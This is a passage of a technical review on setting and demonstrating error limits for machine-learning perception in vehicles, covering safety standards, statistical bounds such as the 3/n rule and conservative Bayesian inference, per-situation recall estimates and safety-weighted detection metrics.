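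P > 1 − L/D

where P is the probability that an output falls within a safe range, L is the highest tolerable rate of dangerous failures per hour, and D is the number of demands per hour. The reasoning behind it is short. A component that faces D demands an hour and gives an unsafe output on a fraction 1 − P of them fails D × (1 − P) times an hour, and this has to stay below L.

The specification groups these probabilities into performance classes. Morikawa and Matsubara match SIL 3 with class E, which requires P to exceed 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. SIL 3 allows at most 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, so the two figures agree if the component receives four demands an hour. As with a failure rate, the limit depends on the unit of exposure. If each of the 36,000 images that a van's camera takes in an hour counted as a demand, the limit would be 9,000 times stricter.

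Their example is a network that estimates the distance to an object, with normally distributed errors. If the errors of a van's network have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, class E requires a safe range of 5.6 standard deviations on each side. The van must therefore stay safe when an estimate is wrong by up to 56 centimetres in either direction.

This method does not vote over several images, so it avoids Pai's assumption about repeated misses. But it depends on the shape of the distribution far from its centre, where there are almost no data. If the network confuses two pedestrians once in a million demands and reports the distance to the wrong one, the error may be several metres. This kind of mistake alone would exceed the class E limit by a factor of 40, and a test on 10,000 images would probably not include an example.

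Morikawa and Matsubara compare five ways of fitting machine learning into the safety standards and use rough judgement to score each for cost and difficulty, where lower is better. The sensor criterion gets 5 points, the same as relying on a record of past use, while adding a separate safety monitor gets 7. They also note that few people have experience with the approach, that each industry still has to discuss whether the specification suits learned components, and that developers must repeat the measurements after retraining.

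Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, start from the network and work upwards. They propose to calculate an upper bound on its generalisation error and enter that bound into the hazard analysis, much as engineers enter the failure rate of a relay. The bounds they have in mind take the form

true error ≤ error on the training data + complexity term

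and hold with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%, for every model that the training could have produced. The complexity term is the allowance for fitting the training images. It depends on the range of possible models, the training data and the chosen probability.

In their procedure, developers train the network, measure its errors in controlled experiments and calculate the bound. If the bound is too high, they collect more data, particularly edge cases and near misses, and train again. Once it is low enough, the safety analysts work out how much the network adds to each hazard and check that the hazard stays below its tolerable rate. Using a bound instead of the measured error rate adds some caution. It would also give a learned component a probability with a mathematical basis, which conventional software usually lacks.

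The bounds are too loose for modern networks. These networks have so many adjustable parameters that traditional theory allows for models that memorise their training data and fail on everything else, which makes the complexity term very large. Kaindl and Kramer report that newer bounds were better but still orders of magnitude away from the measured error. Even a bound ten times too high would be useless for Pai's sign detector, because it would show only that a network with a measured miss rate of 10% misses no more than 100% of signs.

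Networks with lower bounds tended to have lower measured errors, so developers could use the bounds to help choose between candidate networks, even though the bounds are far too high to use in a hazard analysis.

The training loop also conflicts with the theory's assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution as the data in use, because every batch of hand-picked edge cases shifts the training data away from that distribution. Kaindl and Kramer acknowledge this and describe their use of the statistics as heuristic. They suggest defining the conditions in which a classifier is competent and having it give no classification outside them. Separate networks, each with its own error rate, might be used for a Californian highway and an old Italian city.

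Of these methods, Pai's use of Hoeffding's inequality gives the most usable number. It applies to one finished network tested on new images, so it needs no complexity term, but it requires a large test set of independent images.

### What standards and regulators ask for

Recent standards documents on AI tell developers to derive a limit for the model and justify it, but largely leave the number to them.

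For road vehicles, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It is a publicly available specification, which a standards body can issue before a full standard, and ISO already lists it for revision. One clause covers "metrics, measurements and threshold design", and another covers the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments.

In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for BSI, the British standards body, Hawkins (2025) applies the specification to a stop-sign detector. Developers must, among other things, trace each safety requirement for the AI to its source, justify why the requirements are reasonable, give every test a pass/fail criterion and report any part of the input space where the system falls short. None of the requirements Hawkins lists sets a maximum error rate.

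His example begins with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. The number of signs a car meets in that distance turns this into a probability of missing any one sign. The camera's frame rate, the car's braking distance and the logic of its decision software then determine how many frames must contain a detection. Hawkins arrives at three requirements for the detector:

- It must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres on the car's path.
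- Where there is no stop sign, it must correctly report none with a probability above 99% per frame.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The steps resemble Pai's, but Hawkins gives neither the starting number of misses nor the arithmetic that leads to 95%, so a reader can't check the result. The 95% also leaves the same gap as Pai's 10%. If each sign appeared in the same number of frames, a detector that found 19 of 20 signs in every frame where they appeared but never found the twentieth would pass, and the car would drive past one stop sign in 20.

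Hawkins then replaces the three requirements with a single one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. For each type of sign, average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall, so it drops when the detector misses signs or reports false ones. It also depends on position, because a detection counts only if its box overlaps sufficiently with the box a person drew. Mean average precision is the mean of these values over the types of sign.

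This score is convenient, but it does not guarantee that a detector meets the requirements the score replaces. A detector that finds 90% of the signs with no false detections has an average precision of 0.90, yet it fails the 95% requirement. The score also uses overlap between boxes, which is not a distance in metres. Hawkins says that developers must justify the threshold by showing that it satisfies all three original requirements, and the safety claim depends on this justification.

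The score must also hold across rain, fog, glare, darkness and damaged or partly hidden signs. The testers added images of extreme conditions and of combinations that human drivers find hard, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. These images are a good way to look for weaknesses, but because of them the score does not estimate how often the detector errs on an ordinary drive. In the example, the chosen network stays at or above 0.90 until the simulated haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale.

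ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers safety functions in general. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no binding requirements. It grades uses of AI by their influence on safety, from D, for AI that cannot affect the safety function, up to A1, for AI inside a safety-related system that can make decisions automatically. The van's pedestrian detector would be in A1.

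India has adopted TR 5469 unchanged as a national standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). According to the standard, accuracy helps developers manage training but is not generally enough to ensure safety. The test data should match the hazard analysis. Developers should check that they have data for every dangerous scenario, that the data cover reasonable variations of each, and that the set is large and diverse enough. They should also check that results stay stable when an input changes in ways that would not matter to a person.

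TR 5469 says the amount of test data should depend partly on how much risk reduction the hazard analysis expects from the AI. Pai makes the same link using Hoeffding's inequality, but TR 5469 gives no formula. It recommends stating a confidence level, such as 95%, and using several metrics, because any single one can hide safety problems. It suggests looking at safety-related misclassifications in particular. It also advises collecting field data after release to check that performance holds up.

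A successor with binding content, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is in development. According to BSI, it comes from a joint group of AI and functional safety specialists and is needed because existing functional safety standards do not comprehensively cover AI. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for Part 1, describes it as requirements for use alongside existing safety standards. These cover terminology, properties, risk factors, processes, methods, techniques and architectures, but the entry does not mention error limits. Part 2 will contain guidance, and Part 3 will contain examples. Comments on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026.

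EASA, the European aviation regulator, has published a concept paper with guidance for machine learning that assists people (Level 1) or works together with them (Level 2). Pai cites the paper as a proposal to tie a network's performance metrics to numerical safety objectives, but finds that it does not explain how to derive valid requirements from such an objective, which metrics to use, or what values are acceptable. His own method is an attempt to fill that gap.

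EASA has since begun to turn its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as a response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes the proposal as a general framework for Levels 1 and 2, with a second proposal planned for 2026 to apply it to individual fields of aviation. EASA slides on the website of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, place the rulemaking in a phase that runs until 2027 and include a third issue of the concept paper.

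| Document | What it sets | What developers must decide |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Dangerous failure rates for each SIL | The network's share of the rate and how to measure it |
| IEC TS 62998-1 | Probability of a safe output for each performance class | The safe range and the error distribution |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Duties to trace, justify and test requirements | The metric, its threshold and the calculation behind it |
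| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No binding values | The metrics, confidence level and amount of test data |
| EASA concept paper | A proposed link between safety objectives and network metrics | The metrics, their values and how to derive them |

These decisions can greatly change the error limit. For a target of 2 in 10,000, a developer can allow the network a miss rate of 12.4% if the 12 images are treated as independent, but only 0.02% if they are assumed to all fail together.

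## How often does the component err in actual use?

A limit of 2 failures in 10,000 approaches is of little use without an estimate of how often the detector actually fails. The usual method is to count errors over a known amount of use, then calculate how much higher the true rate could be if the count was low by chance.

### What counts as one trial

Suppose the delivery van's camera sees 40 people in an hour, each in 30 images, which makes 1,200 views of a person. The detector misses 60 of these views. Thirty of the misses are of 30 different people, once each. The other 30 are all of one man, whom it never finds and who is one of ten people to step into the van's path. If no image contains two misses, this invented hour gives five different rates:

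| Unit | Errors | Trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 60 | 36,000 | 0.17% |
| View of a person | 60 | 1,200 | 5% |
| Person | 1 | 40 | 2.5% |
| Encounter in the van's path | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Hour | 1 | 1 | 1 per hour |

The rate per image is low mainly because most images show no people, and driving the van on empty roads could lower it further. The rate per encounter is more relevant to safety, but it comes from only ten trials, so it is much less precise than the rate per view.

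Whether an encounter counts as a failure depends on the rest of the system. In *The missing link* (2021), Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues look for sequences of misread images that would cause a crash in a given traffic scenario. For a car waiting to turn left, that means any run of misses long enough for the software to treat the road as clear while another car approaches. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies their method to a car that has stopped ahead. The tracking software keeps the stopped car in memory until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash, so the encounter fails only when the run of misses reaches 14.

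Experiments in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) also support counting runs of missed detections. When an autonomous vehicle followed another car, collisions became rarer as it detected that car more often, but only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more. If the gaps were short enough, the vehicle could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate.

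An hourly collision rate takes another step, because many errors happen when nothing is in the way. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, multiply the rate of perception errors by the probability that the traffic at that moment would turn an error into a collision:

collisions per hour = perception errors per hour × P(dangerous situation)

They calculate this separately for each type of error, type of driving and range of speeds, and weight the results by how often each type of driving occurs. With data from German motorways, a goal of one collision in a million hours required a perception error rate below 10⁻⁵. The multiplication assumes that errors and dangerous situations occur independently. Splitting the calculation by speed and type of driving helps, but the product is still too low when one cause affects both, as when heavy rain blinds a camera and lengthens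 braking distances.

Somebody must also judge afterwards what the right output was, and this is harder in use than on a test set because the output affects what happens next. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) discuss a monitor that either allows a car's planned move or stops it. If the monitor allows the move, the recording usually shows whether that was right. If the car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have been unnecessary or it may have prevented a crash, so the assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. They count each decision by the monitor, rather than each sensor reading, as one trial, and concede that even successive decisions are only approximately independent.

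### Three divided by n

The simplest result to interpret is a test with no errors. If the true error probability is p and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If the true probability were higher than 3/n, a run of n trials without an error would have had less than a 5% chance.

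Testers therefore need about 30,000 encounters without a failure to show that a detector fails in fewer than one encounter in 10,000. They need about 47,000 if one failure occurs and about 63,000 if two occur. Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the sample size for the aircraft sign detector, would require 184 million encounters for a tolerance of one in 10,000, because its bound does not get tighter when the measured rate is close to zero.

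The rule also applies to hours instead of trials. For a limit of one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, it gives 300 million hours, which is what Braband and Schäbe require for SIL 4. A single van would take about 34,000 years to accumulate that many hours.

The same rule gives an estimate for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), a RAND Corporation study found that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe.

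All these figures require independent trials. If 30,000 images come from 1,000 encounters and the misses cluster by encounter, the test may provide little more evidence than 1,000 trials, which would raise the bound from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for this by adding a second unknown, the probability that a run fails when the previous one did. The assessor then states how confident they are that failures tend to follow one another.

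### Can a set of images ever be large enough?

The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are a random sample of actual use. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that image sets almost never are, and that collecting more images doesn't help. People often take test images from search engines or existing collections, which may contain too many sunny scenes and too few dark ones. For a test of n images out of N possible ones, Goldman and Tsotsos give the expected squared error of the measured accuracy as

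E[ρ²] × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²

Here σ² measures how much the model's accuracy varies from image to image, and ρ is the correlation between whether an image is in the test set and whether the model gets it right. In a random sample, ρ is almost zero and the error shrinks as n grows. If the sample isn't random, even a tiny correlation can produce a large error despite a huge n, because N is so large. By one cautious estimate, there are at least 10⁴⁰⁰ possible photographs of modest size.

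Their example assumes a correlation of 0.1 and a test on half of all possible images. The measured accuracy could then be off by about 5 percentage points, which is no better than a random sample of 100 images. They conclude that testers would need at least half of all possible images to get within 5 points. This conclusion is too strong because, by their own limit on ρ, a correlation of 0.1 is impossible when the sample is a tiny fraction of the whole. The example therefore does not apply to test sets of realistic size.

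Their more general point holds, because nobody can tell how wrong a non-random sample is from the sample alone. In the invented counts for the van, recall was 0.97 on the recorded drives but would be 0.89 on evening deliveries. The gap would be the same whether the recordings included a thousand pedestrians or a million.

The title of their paper, which includes the phrase "you will never have enough images", is therefore a little misleading, because the problem is how people choose the images. If the sample is random, 30,000 encounters without a failure give the same bound on the failure rate however many images are possible. Goldman and Tsotsos accept that all the X-rays a hospital takes in a year can serve as a random sample for that hospital, if its X-rays change little from year to year. A fleet operator could similarly draw encounters at random from its recordings, although the sample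 would represent only the roads and months recorded.

### Starting from prior evidence

Bayesian methods can reduce the number of trials needed by using evidence from before the test. The assessor starts with a probability distribution for the error rate, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. A prior that treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely gives almost exactly the 3/n rule. Fewer trials are enough only if the assessor already has reason to expect a low rate. If the test produces few or no failures, the result then depends heavily on the prior.

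Conservative Bayesian inference keeps the assessor from assuming more than the evidence supports. The assessor makes only a limited statement, such as 90% confidence that the rate is below some goal, and then uses the least favourable prior that fits it. Zhao and colleagues apply this to fatal crashes. They write p for the rate the assessor wants to claim, ε for a stricter engineering goal and θ for the prior confidence that the car meets that goal. If the car drives n miles without a fatality, the least favourable prior puts probability θ on a rate of ε and the rest on a rate just above p. Confidence in the claim is then at least

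θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting this to 0.95, which is odds of 19 to 1, gives

n ≈ [ln 19 − ln(θ/(1 − θ))] / (p − ε)

In their example, p is the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile and ε is one hundredth of that. They calculated the mileage for prior confidence of 10% and 90%, and the other two rows follow from the formula.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver | Fatality-free miles needed |
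|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who is already 95% confident needs no test driving, so the case for the car depends on how well the evidence supports θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing this evidence from simulations, the record of similar systems, and verification of a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car without machine learning. The subsystem is probably the best source, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. Verifying it supports confidence in the whole car but provides little information about how often the pedestrian detector errs.

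The assessor also cannot claim a fatality rate below ε, however far the car drives without a fatality, because the prior gives no reason to believe the rate is that low.

The conservative method becomes very strict after a fatality. To claim a rate of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ per mile after one death, an assessor using this method with θ at 90% needs 3.88 billion miles, while one with the uniform prior needs 1.15 billion. Because the least favourable prior now assumes that a safe car would have only one fatality in 10¹⁵ miles, the lowest rate that Zhao and colleagues consider possible, a single death is strong evidence that the car is unsafe.

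The level of detail in the log can also change the result. Salako and Muhammad compare a log that records only the number of errors with one that separates false positives from false negatives. If there are no errors, the test burden is the same with either log. But suppose one false positive occurs, and the assessor has set a minimum for the total error rate but not for each type of error. Under the least favourable prior, a safe monitor makes only false negatives, so the false positive proves the monitor unsafe, and no amount of further error-free use can restore confidence.

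An assessor with the less detailed log would not know the type of error and would calculate a finite number of further trials. The less detailed log therefore leads to a more optimistic answer, even though both assessors use a conservative method. Setting a tiny minimum for each type of error, such as 10⁻¹⁵, makes the number finite for the detailed log too, so the conclusion can depend on a value too small to measure.

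### One estimate for each situation

A single error probability poorly describes a detector that does well by day and badly in fog. The alternative is to split the ODD into situations, estimate an error probability for each, and weight the estimates by how often each situation occurs in the operational profile. Survey statisticians use the same method, called post-stratification, to correct non-random samples. Goldman and Tsotsos doubt that it works for images, because it requires reliable outside figures for the size of each group and an unbiased sample within each group. Weather records can show how often fog occurs, but showing that the foggy images in a test set are typical of fog is harder.

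Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, a paper from August 2026, apply the idea to a real object detector. For each situation, their method keeps a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe an unknown probability. It starts out flat, as if the detector had already found one person and missed one. After r detections and s misses,

estimated recall = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2)

uncertainty u = 2/(r + s + 2)

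The uncertainty starts at 1 and approaches 0 as data accumulate. When the system can't identify the situation with certainty, it divides each result among the possible situations in proportion to their estimated probabilities. If it estimates an 80% chance of rain, for example, a miss adds 0.8 to the misses in rain and 0.2 to the misses in dry weather.

Herd and colleagues first simulated a detector with known failure rates in eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day. After 5,000 cycles, the estimates had converged towards the true rates but were less certain for the rarer combinations.

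The researchers then trained YOLOv12, a neural network that detects objects, on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 labelled driving images. They tested it on 10,000 images, with labels for the weather and time of day. For people, the results included:

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
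| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled recall is almost the same as the recall in clear daytime, so the problem in fog can't be seen from it. The detector is very likely worse in fog, but it is unclear how much worse, because the foggy figure comes from only 22 people and its 95% interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.44. Missing a labelled person who is far away or mostly hidden is not always dangerous, so a recall of 0.65 does not mean that a car would endanger a third of the people it meets.

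An operator can reweight these figures for a different profile. If a van meets people only in clear daytime and in fog at dawn or dusk, its expected recall is

with 1% in fog: 0.99 × 0.650 + 0.01 × 0.250 = 0.646

with 20% in fog: 0.80 × 0.650 + 0.20 × 0.250 = 0.570

When 20% of people are in fog, about a third of all misses happen there, and uncertainty about recall in fog alone means that overall recall could be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.61. Estimating recall in fog to within 2 percentage points would take about 1,800 people in fog. They are so rare in the test images that finding that many would mean labelling two million people. Collecting foggy images on purpose is much cheaper, and weighting the results by the profile afterwards stops the extra images from distorting overall recall.

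Herd and colleagues also combine all the situations into one estimate, weighting each by how often it occurs in the data. The combined recall is again 0.653, but u is 0.00174, about 21 times the pooled value of 0.000081. For bicycles, cars and trucks, the factor is between 15 and 25. The 95% interval widens by a smaller factor. When the estimates are converted back into Beta distributions, it is about ±2.8 percentage points for the combined estimate and ±0.6 for the pooled one.

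They consider the pooled estimate overconfident because it assumes constant conditions and hides the situations with little data. This argument is only partly convincing. If each situation is as common in use as in the data, a weighted recall has about the same margin of error as a pooled one under ordinary statistics, because both are calculated from the same 24,650 people. Much of the factor of 21 probably comes from subjective logic, the set of rules CUBICS uses to combine estimates. If the situations are more or less common in use than in the data, a wider interval is not enough. For a van with 20% of its encounters in fog, the recall is 0.570, which is well outside even the wider interval.

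The initial guess for recall affects the estimate most where data are scarce. When Herd and colleagues changed that guess from 0.5 to 0.1 or 0.9, the estimate for clear daytime stayed at 0.650, but the estimate for fog ranged from 0.217 to 0.283. They describe the shift as roughly 3%, though the lowest and highest estimates differ by nearly 7 percentage points. The test images included one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS estimates recall for that condition at 0.33 instead of 0, with an uncertainty of 0.67.

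To test the effect of mislabelled weather, they moved up to half of the clear daytime results into two harder situations, snowy nights and fog. The estimate for snowy nights, which had plenty of data, rose moderately, but even a little mislabelling visibly raised the estimate for fog. Under the update formula, moving 1% of the clear daytime results, about 42 people, into fog raises the fog estimate from 0.25 to 0.51.

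Herd and colleagues report that uncertainty increases with mislabelling, and conclude that mislabelling does not lead to falsely precise estimates. Their formula implies the opposite, since the uncertainty for fog (u) would fall from 0.083 to 0.030 as the number of people apparently seen in fog rose from 22 to 64. It would be worth having people check every weather label for rare situations.

### Changes in the world and in the model

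CUBICS gives old and new results equal weight, so it reacts slowly to drift, a gradual change in performance. If recall in clear daytime fell from 0.65 to 0.50, the estimate would still be 0.64 after another 424 people. Herd and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest discounting older results, but discounting limits how low an error rate the data can establish. Suppose a fleet has 30,000 encounters a month and halves the weight of past results every month. The weighted total never exceeds 60,000 encounters, so even with no errors, the data cannot support a claimed error rate much below one in 20,000.

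*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that testing supports a claim only about the version tested, so strictly, a model update resets the count to zero. Zhao and colleagues offer a compromise in which the assessor states how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one. In their example, the old version has driven the 69 million fatality-free miles needed for the claim above.

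| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the assessor was 90% confident from the start that the old version met the engineering goal, but believes only that the new version is probably no worse. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

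Confidence that a new context is no worse than the old one is easier to justify for a change of season, because weather records show which conditions will become rarer. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of a car that drives through winter and then summer, when adverse scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of the total. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter and wants to claim a failure probability of at most one in 1,000 scenarios. With 200 failure-free scenarios from summer, adding 1,000 from winter raises confidence in the claim from 84% to 90%. About 120 more summer scenarios would have had the same effect. Further winter driving adds less and less, because the assessor's prior beliefs limit how high the confidence can rise.

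Estimates by situation can also miss conditions that nobody has listed. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, many with little or no data, and errors can still cluster within a single combination. Herd and colleagues give the example of dark clothing at night. Finer categories would reveal more of these clusters but leave fewer people in each category.

The 3/n rule can at least give an upper bound on how common unlisted situations are. If 30,000 randomly chosen encounters all fit the listed situations, then with 95% confidence no more than about one encounter in 10,000 falls outside them. If the detector failed in all of those, its failure rate would rise by up to one in 10,000, which is half the total allowed for the aircraft sign detector. The bound holds only if the people reviewing the recordings recognise unlisted situations, and they might well file a man carrying a large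 mirror across the road at noon under "clear, daytime".

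## How can the severity of an error be measured?

Recall gives the same weight to missing a pedestrian on the far pavement as to missing one directly in front of the car. Researchers have tried to separate such errors by weighting each one according to the physical danger of the situation, or by working out how it would change what the vehicle does next. Most of this work concerns cars. Much of it dates from 2020 to 2022 and used detectors that newer ones have since replaced, so the older scores below are useful for comparing metrics but not for judging today's detectors.

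*Metrics for Machine Learning Models to Facilitate SOTIF Analysis in Autonomous Vehicles* (Madala and Avalos Gonzalez, 2023) proposes scenario-based metrics that focus more on whether a wrong output leads to a crash or near crash. ISO 21448 covers SOTIF, the safety of the intended functionality.

In UL Solutions' interview *SOTIF Analysis of Machine Learning Models in Autonomous vehicles*, Madala adds that the metrics should cover operating conditions, the attributes of people and objects, near misses and speed. He judges any metric first by whether it helps engineers tell if the vehicle will meet its acceptance criteria. He considers it an open question how to derive an acceptable level of model performance from those criteria.

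### A parked car and a cyclist

Suppose the delivery van drives down a street at 8 metres per second, about 29 km/h, with ten objects in view. One is a car parked at the kerb 80 metres ahead, 3 metres to the side of the van's path. Another is a cyclist 10 metres ahead in the van's lane, riding in the same direction at 3 metres per second. Detector A misses only the parked car, and detector B misses only the cyclist, so both have a recall of 0.9. The van will hit the cyclist in two seconds unless it brakes. It will drive past the parked car in ten seconds.

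An early attempt to score such cases differently came from the University of Tübingen. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, describe a metric that they first presented at a conference in 2020. It starts from two ordinary measures of detection, an accuracy and an average overlap:

accuracy = 1 − (misses + false positives) / objects present

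The overlap of a detected object is the area shared by its predicted and true boxes, divided by the total area they cover. The detection score, S_D, is the mean of the accuracy and the average overlap. Volk and colleagues reduce this score in several ways. The closer an object is, the more exactly its box has to match its true size. A time factor also lowers the score for late detection. It stays at 1 for a delay of up to 0.1 seconds after an object enters the danger zone, then falls to 0 when the delay reaches the time the vehicle needs to stop.

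The largest reduction is for a possible collision. The program predicts where the vehicle and every real object will be over the braking time plus 10%. If an undetected object comes closer than a safe distance, the program treats the miss as critical. The safe distances come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical model of careful driving. The program then estimates the impact speed from the velocities and directions, and considers whether the other party is in a vehicle with a crumple zone or is a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. The result is one of four factors:

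| Likely result of the collision | Factor |
|---|---|
| Little or no effect | 0.9 |
| Risk of minor injury | 0.75 |
| Risk of serious injury | 0.5 |
| High probability of death | 0 |

The lowest factor in each image multiplies the score for that image. Volk and colleagues build a tracking score, S_T, in a similar way, and the final score is

S = w_D · S_D + w_T · S_T

where the two weights add up to 1. They label anything above 0.8 "excellent" and anything up to 0.2 "insufficient". In the van's street, detector B's score would drop by one of the four factors, depending on the impact speed. Detector A's would not, because the van could stop long before it reached the parked car.

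Volk and colleagues give a similar case using KITTI, a collection of recorded drives. They raised the speeds to create a collision course. The detector found five of nine objects and made no false detections, so its precision was 1 and its recall 0.56. One of the four objects it missed was a cyclist on a collision course, and S was 0.

They also compared S with mean average precision (mAP) for three image detectors, on KITTI and in simulation:

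| Detector | KITTI: mAP | KITTI: S | Motorway: mAP | Motorway: S | Country road: mAP | Country road: S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| RRC | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

On KITTI, Faster R-CNN scores much higher than YOLOv3 in mean average precision but slightly lower in S, which suggests that Faster R-CNN missed or misplaced more of the objects that mattered. On the simulated motorway, RRC found the fewest objects but the most that were relevant to a collision. It got its highest score on the country road, where its recall was only 0.14, but that scene contained two objects, and one was too far away to matter. The two metrics can therefore disagree, but Volk and colleagues did not compare either with actual collisions, so the table is not enough to determine which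 is the better guide to safety.

### Weighted recall and precision

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, keep the familiar recall and precision but give each object a weight between 0 and 1. They calculate three values for it: its present distance d, the closest distance r at which it would pass the vehicle if both kept their current velocities, and the time t until that moment. Each value gets its own score:

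κ_d = max(0, 1 − (d/D)²)

κ_r = max(0, 1 − (r/R)²)

κ_t = max(0, 1 − (t/T)²)

D, R and T are the limits beyond which a distance or a time no longer counts. The object's weight combines the three:

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t)

Safety-weighted recall is then the total weight of the objects found, divided by the total weight of all objects present. One of their settings has D at 30 metres, R at 20 metres and T at 8 seconds. In the van's street, it gives

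cyclist: κ_d = 0.89, κ_r = 1, κ_t = 0.94, so κ = 1

parked car: κ_d = 0, κ_r = 0.98, κ_t = 0, so κ = 0.98

The two weights are almost equal, which is undesirable. The parked car gets a high weight because the van will pass within 3 metres of it, and Ceccarelli and Montecchi chose the formula so that a high value for any of the three scores makes the whole weight high. In one of their street scenes, a row of cars that the vehicle passes closely gets a κ_r near 1.

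If each of the other eight objects has a weight of 0.5, the weighted recalls are:

| Position of the parked car | A, which misses the car | B, which misses the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| At the kerb, 3 metres from the van's path | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| In a side street, 25 metres from the van's path | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The metric separates the detectors clearly only when the parked car is well away from the van's path. Lowering R to 5 metres, the smallest value that Ceccarelli and Montecchi tried, reduces the kerbside car's weight to 0.64, which is still high for a car that the van will drive past.

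The figures in the table are for detectors that estimate position and speed correctly. In the full formula, the numerator of the recall uses the detector's own estimates, so a detector can raise its recall by overestimating how dangerous objects are. If detector B estimates a weight of 0.6 for each of the other eight objects, its recall in the side-street case rises from 0.80 to 0.96, even though it still misses the cyclist.

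This lowers the matching measure of precision, called reliability-weighted precision. To calculate it, the true weight of the detected objects is divided by the sum of the detector's estimate of their weight and the weight of any phantoms, which are objects that do not exist. For B it would fall to 4/4.8, or 0.83. A phantom near the vehicle lowers the precision more than one far away. Ceccarelli and Montecchi use "reliability" to mean driving without needless interruptions.

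They ranked nine detectors under each of 1,500 combinations of D, R and T, using nuScenes, a collection of 20-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. They then compared each ranking with the one from ordinary average precision. When a detection had to be within 0.5 metres of the true position, the two rankings differed for 567 of the combinations. With a limit of 4 metres, they differed for 1,425.

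These counts overstate the disagreement, because most of the detectors were already nearly tied. Ceccarelli and Montecchi list full scores for four combinations chosen from those with the largest changes in ranking. Even there, no two detectors that swapped places were more than 0.011 apart in average precision. In one case, the leader scored 0.889 and the runner-up 0.886, and weighting the objects put the runner-up ahead by 0.9293 to 0.9264. A different sample of streets could easily have reversed such small differences.

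### Seconds to impact and metres per second squared

The simplest measure of danger is the time to collision, the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the vehicle is closing on it. For the cyclist, it is two seconds. Studies usually draw the line between critical and uncritical somewhere between one and four seconds. The Tübingen group replaces the line with a curve in a newer metric, which Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) present in *EPSM*:

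criticality = 1 / (1 + e^(3(TTC − 2.5)))

Here TTC is the time to collision in seconds. The criticality is about 0.99 at one second, 0.82 at two and 0.01 at four.

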